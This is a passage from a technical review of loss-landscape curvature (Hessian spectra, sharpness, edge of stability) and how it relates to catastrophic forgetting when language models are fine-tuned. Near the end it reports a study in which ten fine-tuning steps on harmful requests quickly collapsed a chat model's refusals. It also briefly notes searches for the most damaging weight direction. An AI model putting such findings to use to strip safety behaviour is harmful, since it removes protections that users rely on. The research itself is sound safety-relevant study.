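The figures in the table are rough because they come from a single random starting vector. A count of 0.6 or 1.6 could therefore represent one eigenvector. The two lowest values differ by only 1% and may be the same eigenvalue found twice. Granziol's rounding analysis also suggested a noise floor of about 10⁻⁶ for the weights, far above every weight outside the bulk, but Granziol considered this floor too conservative and didn't apply it.

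On news articles, the same model had similar extremes, −72,160 and 23,686, but the bulk was at 0.0000011, about 13,000 times lower than the 0.0145 measured on Wikipedia. Granziol expects that repeating the Wikipedia run with another starting vector would probably give a bulk close to the lower figure. The evidence is therefore stronger for a few very sharp directions than for any particular average curvature. It is also unclear whether the bulk directions are exactly flat or only nearly flat.

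### The 120-billion-weight estimate

Granziol and Juarev later estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, which they believe is the first such estimate at the 100-billion scale. They again used wikitext-2, in sequences of only 64 tokens, and ran ten Lanczos iterations without correcting for duplicates. The estimated spectrum included extremely large negative eigenvalues, which they interpret as a sign that the model had not memorised the text.

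They call the plot "only indicative", since they don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on and couldn't repeat the measurement with samples of different sizes. A small sample widens a spectrum at both ends, so some of the negative curvature could be sampling noise. The short sequences are also a limitation, because a loss computed over 64 tokens can't measure damage to abilities that need a long context.

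In the same study, the spectrum of Pythia-1.4B stayed fairly consistent when the finite-difference step varied tenfold. Granziol and Juarev suggest that overall curvature becomes more stable as models grow, but they compared Pythia-1.4B with only one smaller model, Pythia-160M.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The spectrum also changes during training, and researchers have followed its largest eigenvalue most closely. In plain gradient descent, the learning rate η limits how large this eigenvalue can be before training becomes unstable. If the weights are at a distance x from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, the slope there is λx, so one step moves them to (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot the bottom but end up half as far from it. With λ = 210, the factor is −1.1, and each step takes them further away. Training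 becomes unstable when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 200 in this example.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, training would diverge once sharpness exceeded 2/η, where η is the learning rate, but neural network training usually doesn't. Kalra and colleagues describe the typical course at a constant learning rate. Sharpness falls at first, then rises steadily to about 2/η (progressive sharpening), then oscillates around that value (the edge of stability).

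A feedback loop keeps sharpness near the threshold 2/η. When sharpness exceeds it, the weights swing more and more widely across the valley. This pushes them towards regions where the valley is less steep, so sharpness drops below the threshold, the swings die down, and sharpness starts to rise again. This loop could not occur in a quadratic landscape, where curvature is the same everywhere. The Hessian therefore changes as the weights move, and a value of H measured before fine-tuning may not hold further along the update.

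Since the threshold depends on the learning rate, the sharpness of the trained model does too. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style models on web text using three learning rates. They used Adam, for which the relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness and the threshold is

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. With η = 0.0003 and β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is about 127,000, and a weight decay of 0.1 lowers it by only 2. Preconditioned sharpness went down while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate decayed.

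They then looked for the same pattern in the checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. Pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens, with a learning rate that warmed up for 2,000 steps and then declined towards a tenth of its peak. Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, covered another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly early in pretraining, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining and all of mid-training.

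The rise is expected when the learning rate falls, because a lower rate raises the threshold. But OLMo-2 7B had only one pretraining schedule, so its checkpoints can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of longer training. The smaller models provide better evidence for the learning rate's effect, because their sharpness changed direction when the schedule did.

Critical sharpness can also rise without any increase in the plain Hessian's eigenvalues, if Adam's divisors shrink or its steps align more closely with sharp directions. The OLMo-2 result therefore doesn't show that the pretraining loss became sharper in the directions a later fine-tuning run would take.

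### Spectra during fine-tuning

*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (Schioppa, 2024), an early study of fine-tuning, tested whether patterns found in small classifiers also hold for pretrained language models. Schioppa fine-tuned RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large to sort pairs of sentences into three classes, and BART to summarise news articles. Compressing each Hessian-vector product to about a million numbers with random projections made it possible to estimate eigenvalues in a 1,000-dimensional space. For GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million weights, storing the uncompressed vectors would have taken 3 terabytes.

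In small classifiers, negative eigenvalues gradually disappear during training. Schioppa measured the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue's size to that of the largest positive one. This ratio shrank over time in GPT-2 Large and BART but stayed higher in RoBERTa.

Small classifiers also tend to have one fewer outlier than they have classes, which would mean two outliers for a three-class task, and their gradient aligns with the outlier directions. Schioppa counted every eigenvalue above 20% of the largest as an outlier and found six in RoBERTa. The gradient alignment was 27% in RoBERTa, 35% in GPT-2 Large and 8% in BART, lower than in the earlier networks. Even 8% is far above chance, because a random direction in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions would have almost no overlap with a handful of others. Earlier work had linked outliers to a lack of normalization layers, but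 these models have such layers and still developed outliers.

The training recipe may determine whether negative eigenvalues disappear. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) measured the Hessian within a fixed set of 24 dimensions while models learned MNLI, another three-way task on sentence pairs. It compared three training conditions, Balanced, Light and Heavy. In all three Balanced runs, the negative eigenvalues had vanished by the middle checkpoint. At the end of training, the Light runs still had 3 on average and the Heavy runs 4.3. These eigenvalues were tiny; the most negative one in each Heavy run averaged −0.0000024. The 24 dimensions also cover only a small part of the loss landscape.

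With LoRA, the spectrum also depends on how training initialises the thin matrices. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) estimated the largest eigenvalue for the LoRA weights of Qwen3's query matrices, one layer at a time, on a set of mathematics problems. All five alternative initialisations it tested gave higher curvature at the start of training than standard LoRA. These eigenvalues measure curvature with respect to the LoRA weights only, so they aren't directly comparable with those of the full model.

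All three studies measured the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, not that of the old loss.

### Evidence from evolution strategies

Evolution strategies can fine-tune a model without gradients. Each round makes several copies of the model with random noise added to all the weights, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original weights towards the copies that scored well. About 30 copies can be enough for a model with billions of weights, although classical theory suggests that the number needed should grow with the number of weights. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that most of the improvement comes from a small set of strongly curved directions, and that this set doesn't grow in proportion to model size.

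They tested the idea on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using mathematics word problems, science questions and a test of common sense. For each setting, they made batches of 240 noisy copies, scored them on 320 questions and calculated the expected gain from the best of N copies. In many settings, most copies were worse than the original. But at a suitable noise level, the best of 30 copies beat the original at every model size, and the gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for both large and small models.

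Liang and colleagues also draw evidence from how the reward changed during training. With fixed settings, it often climbed, peaked and then declined, both with evolution strategies and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They reproduced this pattern in a simplified quadratic model with 128 directions, 16 with curvature 1 and 112 with curvature 0.05. Progress is about 20 times faster along the sharp directions, which produces the early climb, while noise slowly builds up along the flat ones.

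In this model, movement along a flat direction eventually reduces reward about as much as movement along a sharp one. Lower curvature means that moving a given distance reduces reward less, but it also lets the weights drift further. Together, the 112 flat directions therefore reduce reward about seven times as much as the 16 sharp ones. Only exactly flat directions leave reward unchanged, so it matters whether the bulk of a real spectrum is at zero or slightly above it. Long, noisy training could do considerable damage through many directions that each look harmless.

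Liang and colleagues did not measure full Hessian spectra, and their results with noisy copies have a simpler possible explanation. If the reward were linear in the weights, random noise would change it by normally distributed amounts. The spread would depend on the slope and the size of the noise, but not on the number of weights. The best of 30 copies would on average be about two standard deviations above the original in a model of any size. Curvature adds an average loss proportional to the trace of the Hessian. The experiment is therefore evidence that the total curvature is not too large relative to the slope, but it can't show how many directions share that curvature.

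The figure of 30 copies may not reflect the landscape either. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with only two pairs of noisy copies per step. Accuracy collapsed in every case when they rescaled the reward differences to a standard size, as their default implementation does. Without rescaling, accuracy never collapsed, and it improved in every case except the smallest model on mathematics problems.

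With two pairs, rescaling gives a negligible difference in reward the same weight as a large one, so the model keeps taking full-sized steps on almost no information. Cho and Han conclude that failure with few copies can come from the implementation. They also explain why large learning rates work by assuming a spectrum in which the eigenvalues fall roughly as the inverse square of their rank, but they acknowledge that the values they chose are unverified for their models.

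### The missing before-and-after comparison

No one appears to have published Hessian spectra of the same billion-weight model before and after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people prefer. The largest models with published spectra, the 70-billion-weight Llama and OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model, had both already been trained further after pretraining. Without spectra of the same models before that further training, we can't tell which features it produced.

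A smaller example has the same problem. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) computed a spectrum for a Llama 2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics and found that the eigenvalues shrank at least as fast as a power law. It varied only the 128 largest singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs, and left out the curvature between layers.

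Most studies that track curvature directly through fine-tuning use much smaller models, as Schioppa's does. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) tracked the 50 largest eigenvalues of BERT-base over five passes through a small dataset of sentence pairs. For large models, the closest substitute is a measurement of OLMo-2 7B during mid-training, which included some instruction-following data. However, about half of the training mixture was ordinary pretraining text, and the measurement covered only one direction at each checkpoint.

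Changes in the weight matrices have been easier to study than changes in curvature. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) compared the query, key and value matrices of language models before and after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The singular values barely changed, but the singular vectors rotated, by 25 to 30 degrees for the largest singular values and by nearly 90 degrees for the smallest. The rotations were almost identical for the two kinds of training. Stable singular values don't imply stable curvature, because rotating the singular vectors can change the network's outputs, and therefore the loss and its Hessian, without changing the singular values.

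## Do models that start out sharper forget more?

A developer can measure a model's sharpness before fine-tuning, so this measurement could help them choose a checkpoint or a learning rate. Several studies found that sharper models forget more. But in most of these studies, the sharper models had also trained for longer or at a different learning rate, or fine-tuning had moved their weights further.

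### From a bound to a forecast

Mirzadeh and colleagues derived their bound from the quadratic approximation of forgetting, by replacing the curvature along the update with λ, the largest eigenvalue of H:

forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½λ‖Δ‖²

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if the update points exactly along the sharpest direction.

An upper bound on forgetting may be far above the actual amount. The largest positive eigenvalue in Granziol's estimate for a 70-billion-weight Llama model was 21,408. For an update of length 0.1, the bound therefore allows the loss to rise by 107. A model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5, so this bound rules out almost nothing.

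The bound can also rank models wrongly. Suppose model A has curvature 200 in its sharpest direction, model B has 100, and both have 0.5 in all other directions. Fine-tuning moves them equally far, but A's update has 1% of its squared length in the sharpest direction and B's has 10%. The directional curvatures are then 2.5 for A and 10.45 for B, so B forgets about four times as much as A although its bound is half as high. Sharpness reliably predicts which model forgets more only if the models' updates are about equally long and have similar shares of their squared length in sharp directions.

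The inequality also depends on the quadratic approximation. If the curvature increases along the update, forgetting can exceed ½λ‖Δ‖². A guaranteed bound would need the largest eigenvalue anywhere on the path, which nobody knows in advance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad for large updates, but argue that the loss of a large network is nearly convex around its minima.

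Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the bound on small networks that learned two versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn. The networks differed in dropout, learning rate, batch size and random seed, but all reached roughly 90% accuracy on the second task. The bound correlated strongly with forgetting, but it includes the squared distance the weights moved, so this doesn't show that sharpness alone predicts forgetting. In a longer test with five tasks, the training settings that reduced forgetting lowered both the eigenvalues and the distance moved. The researchers suggest this is because wide minima tend to have smaller weights and therefore lie closer together.

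### Longer pretraining and catastrophic overtraining

Much of the evidence for language models comes from comparing checkpoints from different points in one model's pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following.

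Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every benchmark as pretraining continued. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

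The effect depends on the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its scores on image tasks but lowered some of its language scores. A seven-billion-weight OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 2,500 for the smaller model when the effect appeared, so the larger model may not have trained long enough to show it.

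The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, with the learning rate falling to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights before pretraining, so that models with different amounts of pretraining received equally strong noise.

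The same noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. Springer and colleagues measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity after noise fell early in pretraining because the model improved faster than its sensitivity to noise grew. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and perplexity after noise rose. This turning point came earlier with stronger noise.

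Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each model removed the problem on some tasks but not others. In the main results for the 30-million-weight models, on four of the six fine-tuning tasks, perplexity on web text eventually got worse with longer pretraining.

### A theory of growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simple network that multiplies its input by two d × d matrices and learns to reproduce a target matrix. Starting from small weights, training learns the target's singular values one at a time, largest first. Each singular value σ is a "feature", and learning it lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But the weights that represent the feature also amplify noise. If every weight receives noise of variance γ², learning the feature adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. The net effect is therefore

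change in loss after noise = (2dγ² − σ)σ

Learning a feature of size σ lowers the loss after noise if σ is above 2dγ² and raises it if σ is below. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of size 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5, while one of size 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Since the model learns smaller features as training goes on, extra pretraining eventually raises the loss after noise.

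In this network, each new feature adds 4dσ to the trace of the Hessian, so the average curvature keeps rising. But the largest eigenvalue stays at four times the size of the first feature while the network learns the rest. The theory explains how a model can become more fragile without becoming sharper in the usual sense.

In their theorem about fine-tuning, the new task has the same singular vectors as the old one but different singular values. Features that the model hasn't yet learned in pretraining stay at zero during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can overwrite only learned features. Each learned feature adds the squared difference between its old and new values to the damage. If the new values are large enough compared with the old ones, overtraining is inevitable unless a penalty limits how far the weights move. Such a penalty delays overtraining but makes the model worse at the new task.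 In this theorem, fine-tuning changes more features after longer pretraining, so the extra forgetting doesn't come from curvature alone.

### The role of the learning rate in pretraining

Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens. At the edge of stability, sharpness settles near a ceiling that rises as the learning rate falls, so lowering the rate should produce a sharper model. They looked for this in the published checkpoints of five language models, using the noise-based proxy for sharpness. They had checked that proxy against the largest eigenvalue only in Pythia-14M, a much smaller model.

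Sharpness by this measure rose during the pretraining of all five models. SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B were the most informative because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate was lowered.

Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for 500 steps each and measured how much their average accuracy on six benchmarks fell. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints forgot more. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations more in checkpoints from that point on.

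They propose a mechanism that acts at each training step. In their measurements, the change in representations grew in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in fine-tuning loss grew more slowly. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and curvature 1 along a step. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18 and a step of 0.8 lowers it by 0.48, so the larger steps take 1.5 times as much movement to reach the same total reduction. With a curvature of 2, both steps lower the loss by 0.16, so the larger steps take four times as much movement. A sharp model and a high learning rate therefore make each other's effects worse.

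This mechanism involves the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, whereas the proxy measures how noise changes predictions on pretraining text. Rofin and colleagues suggest that sharpness in the pretraining loss carries over to the fine-tuning loss. Their measurements of the first 100 fine-tuning steps partly support this, because later checkpoints were more likely to overshoot the point along a step where the fine-tuning loss was lowest.

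### Comparisons across tasks and network widths

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (December 2024), Ung, Sun and colleagues compared tasks instead of checkpoints. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2 7B on one task and then on another, for 100 steps each. They used three capability tasks, on school science and common sense, and three safety tasks. In ToxiGenQA, the model judges whether a statement is toxic. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and SaFeRDialogues trains the model to respond well when someone points out that it has said something unsafe. None of the safety tasks measures whether the model refuses harmful requests. The table shows the loss of accuracy on each first task, averaged over the three possible second tasks.

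| First task | Type | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Safety | 34.6 |
| ToxiGenQA | Safety | 16.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Capability | 5.6 |
| CommonsenseQA 2 | Capability | 5.2 |
| SaFeRDialogues | Safety | 2.8 |
| ARC | Capability | 0.5 |

Ung and colleagues estimated the spectral radius of the Hessian, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, after training on the first task, using power iteration on 50 training examples. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA led to markedly sharper minima than training on the capability tasks. In a regression, curvature explained 85% of the variance in average forgetting.

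The regression behind that figure compares only six tasks, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The tasks also differ in loss, answer format and scoring method, any of which could affect both a task's curvature and how far its accuracy can fall. SaFeRDialogues doesn't fit the idea that safety training ends in sharp minima, since its minimum was flatter and the model forgot less of it. It was also the only task with free-form answers, which a separate classifier scored.

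Ung and colleagues found another exception when they varied the learning rate for the safety task trained first. Earlier work suggested that a higher rate should lead to a wider minimum and less forgetting. This held for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues, but the trend reversed for ToxiGenQA. Ung and colleagues suspect that training at the lowest rate had not converged, because accuracy on ToxiGenQA was only 73%, compared with 88% to 91% at the other rates.

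In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) found that sharpness also correlates with forgetting across networks of different widths and training regimes. They trained ResNets, which are image classifiers rather than language models, on Split-CIFAR10, a sequence of five tasks with two kinds of object in each. The training regimes ranged from "lazy", in which a network's internal features barely change, to "rich", in which they change a lot. Sharper networks lost a larger share of their accuracy on earlier tasks, even though the weights of some had moved too far for the quadratic approximation to apply.

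Graldi and colleagues measured this sharpness after each task, on data from the earlier tasks, so it partly reflects how later training had already changed the network, not just the starting model. Richer training also used a higher learning rate, and the two together could have raised both sharpness and forgetting.

Graldi and colleagues report the correlation between sharpness and forgetting only for Split-CIFAR10. On another image dataset, when each task had 40 classes, making training richer beyond a certain point reduced forgetting. They think the broad first task worked like pretraining by teaching features that later tasks could reuse. That case is closer to a pretrained language model, and the correlation might not hold there.

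### Separating sharpness from distance and training history

The controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues best separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In their 30-million-weight models, the distance moved was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining. Models with more pretraining forgot more at the same learning rate, even though they moved about as far as the others. Measuring forgetting in perplexity probably understates the difference, because a given rise in loss adds less perplexity to a model that starts with a lower loss.

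Something about the starting model thus affects forgetting, but sharpness at the starting point doesn't fully explain it. Springer and colleagues computed the quadratic approximation of the loss for three models along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. It matched the true loss close to the start, but the true loss was substantially higher at the distance fine-tuning reached. The same happened with random noise. They conclude that the models become more broadly sensitive than the Hessian at the starting point shows. Measuring sharpness before fine-tuning would therefore miss part of the damage.

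Rofin and colleagues also compared fine-tuning runs on the same starting model. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with higher learning rates had forgotten more. These runs may simply have moved further from the starting weights, since distance grew with the learning rate in Springer and colleagues' models. Rofin and colleagues argue that distance can't easily explain the result, because runs with equal losses have moved equally far in terms of the fine-tuning objective. But two sets of weights can have the same loss and lie at very different distances from the start.

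Training length and learning-rate decay are harder to separate. The models Springer and colleagues trained all ended pretraining at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate can't explain why longer training made them more sensitive. But a longer run with the same schedule shape also takes more steps at low rates. In SmolLM3-3B, long training at a constant rate had little effect on sharpness, which suggests that the steps at falling rates matter more. However, developers often change the training data while the rate is falling, as they did for OLMo-2 7B.

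To test whether learning-rate decay affects sharpness, Rofin and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and seemed to decrease slightly. The experiment was short and used different data from the original pretraining, so it doesn't refute their explanation. But as they acknowledge, the link between learning-rate decay and sharpness remains a correlation. Sharpness-aware pretraining, which Watts and colleagues studied, offers a more direct test because it aims to change sharpness itself.

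No measure of the starting model captures the direction of the update. In Ung and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on ToxiGenQA lost 4 percentage points on that task after further training on CommonsenseQA, but 38 after CommonsenseQA 2. The first task and the training settings were the same, so the starting model's sharpness can't explain the difference. The second task must have changed how far the weights moved, which way they moved, or both.

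## Why would a fine-tuning update fall into sharp directions at all?

Under the quadratic approximation, a random update to a large model would cause almost no forgetting. Real fine-tuning updates do cause forgetting, so either training steers them towards sharp directions or the approximation fails.

### The cost of a random direction

The expected curvature along a random direction is the average curvature, tr(H)/n. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with curvature 1,000 along 100 eigenvectors and zero along all the others. The trace is 100,000, so a random update has a directional curvature of about 0.0001. An update with 1% of its squared length spread over the 100 sharp directions has a directional curvature of 10, 100,000 times higher. If both updates have length 0.1, the random one raises the old loss by 0.0000005 and the other raises it by 0.05.

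Chance can't explain such a difference. A random update puts about one ten-millionth of its squared length into those 100 directions, and this share typically varies by only about 14% from draw to draw.

### Measuring alignment with sharp directions

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, compare real updates with this baseline. Their alignment coefficient α is the curvature along the update divided by the expected curvature along a random direction:

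α = κ(Δ) / (tr(H)/n)

A random update has an α of about 1, and the update with 1% of its squared length in sharp directions has an α of 100,000. The forgetting formula then becomes

forgetting ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δ‖² · tr(H)/n

This only splits the directional curvature into two factors, so it is true by definition wherever the quadratic approximation holds. The evidence is in the measured values of α. The definition also assumes that H has no negative eigenvalues. If a language model has large negative eigenvalues, the trace could be close to zero, and α could be very large or negative without meaning much.

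Peng and colleagues trained networks on an old task, then recorded the updates as the networks began a new one. To find how much of an update lay along sharp directions, they started the Lanczos method from the update itself instead of a random vector. They used three pairs of tasks:

- two groups of classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs
- handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels mixed by a random rotation
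- photographs, then SST-2, a task of judging the sentiment of sentences

Nearly 10% of the first update's squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the share expected for a random update. The alignment coefficient was around 1,000 and stayed high over the first 80 steps. Random updates of the same size caused negligible forgetting. The quadratic approximation accounted for much of the early rise in the old loss, while the slope term explained little of it and sometimes predicted a decrease.

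None of these experiments used a large language model. Even the sentiment task used a small network that was first trained to classify photographs, and only its tokenizer and word embeddings came from a Llama model.

### Low-rank weights as a possible cause

Updates for the new task aligned with sharp directions of the old task's loss even when the old task used photographs and the new one used text, so similar data can't fully explain the alignment. Peng and colleagues conclude that it comes from the weights learned on the old task, because those weights shape both the curvature of the old loss and the gradient of the new one.

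Suppose, for simplicity, that later layers multiply the effect of each weight in a layer on the output by some gain. The old loss's curvature along a weight is then proportional to the square of its gain. The new task's gradient for that weight is proportional to the gain, so the weight's share of the gradient's squared length is also proportional to the square of the gain. The weights with the most curvature therefore also receive the largest updates.

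If ten weights have a gain of 1 and the other 990 have a gain of 0.1, the average curvature is 0.0199. With equally large errors at every output, the curvature along the gradient is 0.507, which gives an α of about 25. If all the gains were equal, α would be 1.

Gains become unequal when weight matrices are close to low-rank, meaning that they pass on a few directions of their input strongly and almost ignore the rest. Peng and colleagues prove a lower bound on α for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L matrices in turn. At the first step of the new task, α is at least about

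n / (2dr)

where d is the width of each layer. The number r is the effective rank of the old task's input–output map after its singular values are raised to the power 2(1 − 1/L). Effective rank is the squared sum of a matrix's singular values divided by the sum of their squares, so it roughly counts the large ones.

With one layer, the singular values are raised to the power zero, so they all become 1 and the bound is ½ for any old task. With two layers, the bound is d/r, so α is at least about 78 for layers 784 wide and an effective rank of 10. More layers raise the bound further. In experiments that varied the rank of the old task, α didn't depend on rank in one-layer networks but was inversely proportional to it in deeper ones.

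The proof assumes that the new task is a random rotation of the old one, and it covers only the first step. Peng and colleagues expect alignment to strengthen early in training and then weaken as the network learns new features. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues propose that the new task's curvature can bend an update towards sensitive directions even if the update starts perpendicular to them.

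Peng and colleagues also intervened on alignment in image classifiers. Existing projection methods, which remove the part of an update that would change how a layer responds to old inputs, lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100. They added a second projection, which removes changes to a layer's output that would strongly affect the old loss. This lowered α further, while the length of the updates and the trace of the old Hessian stayed the same or increased. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, adding the second projection to one such method cut the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks from 10.7 percentage points to 0.9, but accuracy on each task just after training on it fell by about 2 points. Because neither distance nor average curvature fell, this is good evidence that alignment causes forgetting in these networks.

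The evidence from language models is less direct. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) compared each weight matrix's gradient with the Hessian of the same loss and found that the gradient's main directions largely covered the sharpest ones. Forgetting would require the gradient of a new loss to point into the sharp directions of an old one. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning updates stay largely within the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weight matrices. This fits the low-rank explanation, but a dominant direction of a weight matrix isn't necessarily a sharp direction of the loss.

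The optimizer also affects alignment. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) found that updates aligned most with the top eigenvectors under stochastic gradient descent, which follows the plain gradient. Under Adam, alignment was much lower, around 0.05. That is still far above chance in a large network. But values of α from plain gradient descent may overstate alignment in language models, which developers usually train with Adam.

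### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared directions in three chat models with about 7 to 8 billion weights each. They moved the weights along each direction and measured scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests.

The scores formed a basin along random directions, barely changing at first and then collapsing. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's coding score as the random change to each weight grew.

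| Standard deviation of the change to each weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The scores for mathematics and general knowledge didn't change at all up to 0.0015. Larger models had wider basins. The 0.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-weight version had one nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's. The work extends an earlier account of a "safety basin" around models trained to refuse.

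Chen and colleagues then searched for the most damaging direction, using an optimizer that kept the length of the weight change fixed. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted along this direction.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues tested three on Qwen2.5-7B:

- **An official update.** The direction towards Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a further-trained version from the same developer, had a basin much like a random direction's.
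- **Ordinary instruction data.** The direction from one pass through Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers, had a narrower and steeper basin.
- **Harmful examples.** Along the direction from ten steps on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, refusals collapsed quickly but the other abilities survived.

The same update can thus follow a sharp direction for refusals and a flat one for mathematics.

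Chen and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, they put the radius of the random basin at about 251. Training on Alpaca moved the weights by 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates, and training on AdvBench moved them by 0.071. They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, although the weights of one model they compared, a DeepSeek distillation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had moved by 359.

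However, a basin measured along random directions may be narrower in other directions. The AdvBench run covered less than a three-thousandth of the basin's radius, yet refusals collapse quickly along the direction such training takes. Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for every direction, but it is far weaker and applies to a model that adds random noise to its weights before answering. With a noise level of 0.003 and an initial safety score of 0.9, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 after the weights move only 0.004. All the fine-tuning runs they list moved the weights further.

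The basin's flat floor also depends on scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the answers' likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth and had no flat floor. If the probability of a correct one-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, its loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the model still gives that answer. A flat score therefore doesn't imply low curvature. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because models inside it often reworded their answers and still got them right.

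They also tried to reduce the average curvature, which α multiplies in the forgetting formula. They pretrained a 127-million-weight GPT-2 model while adding random noise to its weights, which favours regions where random changes do little harm. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on pretraining text had risen by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained without noise. A model can therefore become more resistant to forgetting without constraining the direction of later updates, at least at this small scale.

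### Updates estimated from random perturbations

If gradients tend to point into sharp directions, a more random update might cause less forgetting. Shu, Mu and Dai (2026), in *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less*, develop this idea for zeroth-order methods, which train a model without computing gradients. These methods nudge the weights both ways along q random directions z₁, …, z_q and use the resulting changes in loss to estimate the slope along each one. For small nudges, the estimated gradient is

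ĝ = (1/q) Σ (zᵢ·g) zᵢ

where g is the true gradient. On average ĝ equals g, but it also contains a great deal of random movement, so its expected squared length is (q + n + 1)/q times that of g.

To separate direction from distance, Shu and colleagues scale ĝ down until its expected squared length matches that of g. The expected curvature along the update is then

(1 − τ)κ(g) + τ · tr(H)/n, with τ = n/(q + n + 1)

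This is a weighted average of the curvature along the gradient and the average curvature. With a billion weights and four random directions, τ is almost exactly 1, so the update is about as harmless as a random one. The randomness reduces forgetting if the gradient has above-average curvature (α above 1) and increases it if α is below 1.

The scaled update also makes very little progress on the new task. Its average component along the gradient is √(q/(q + n + 1)) times the gradient's own length, or about 0.00006 in this example. Without scaling, the update makes the same expected progress as the gradient, to first order. But from the same formulas, its expected damage is then

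1 + 1/q + n/(qα)

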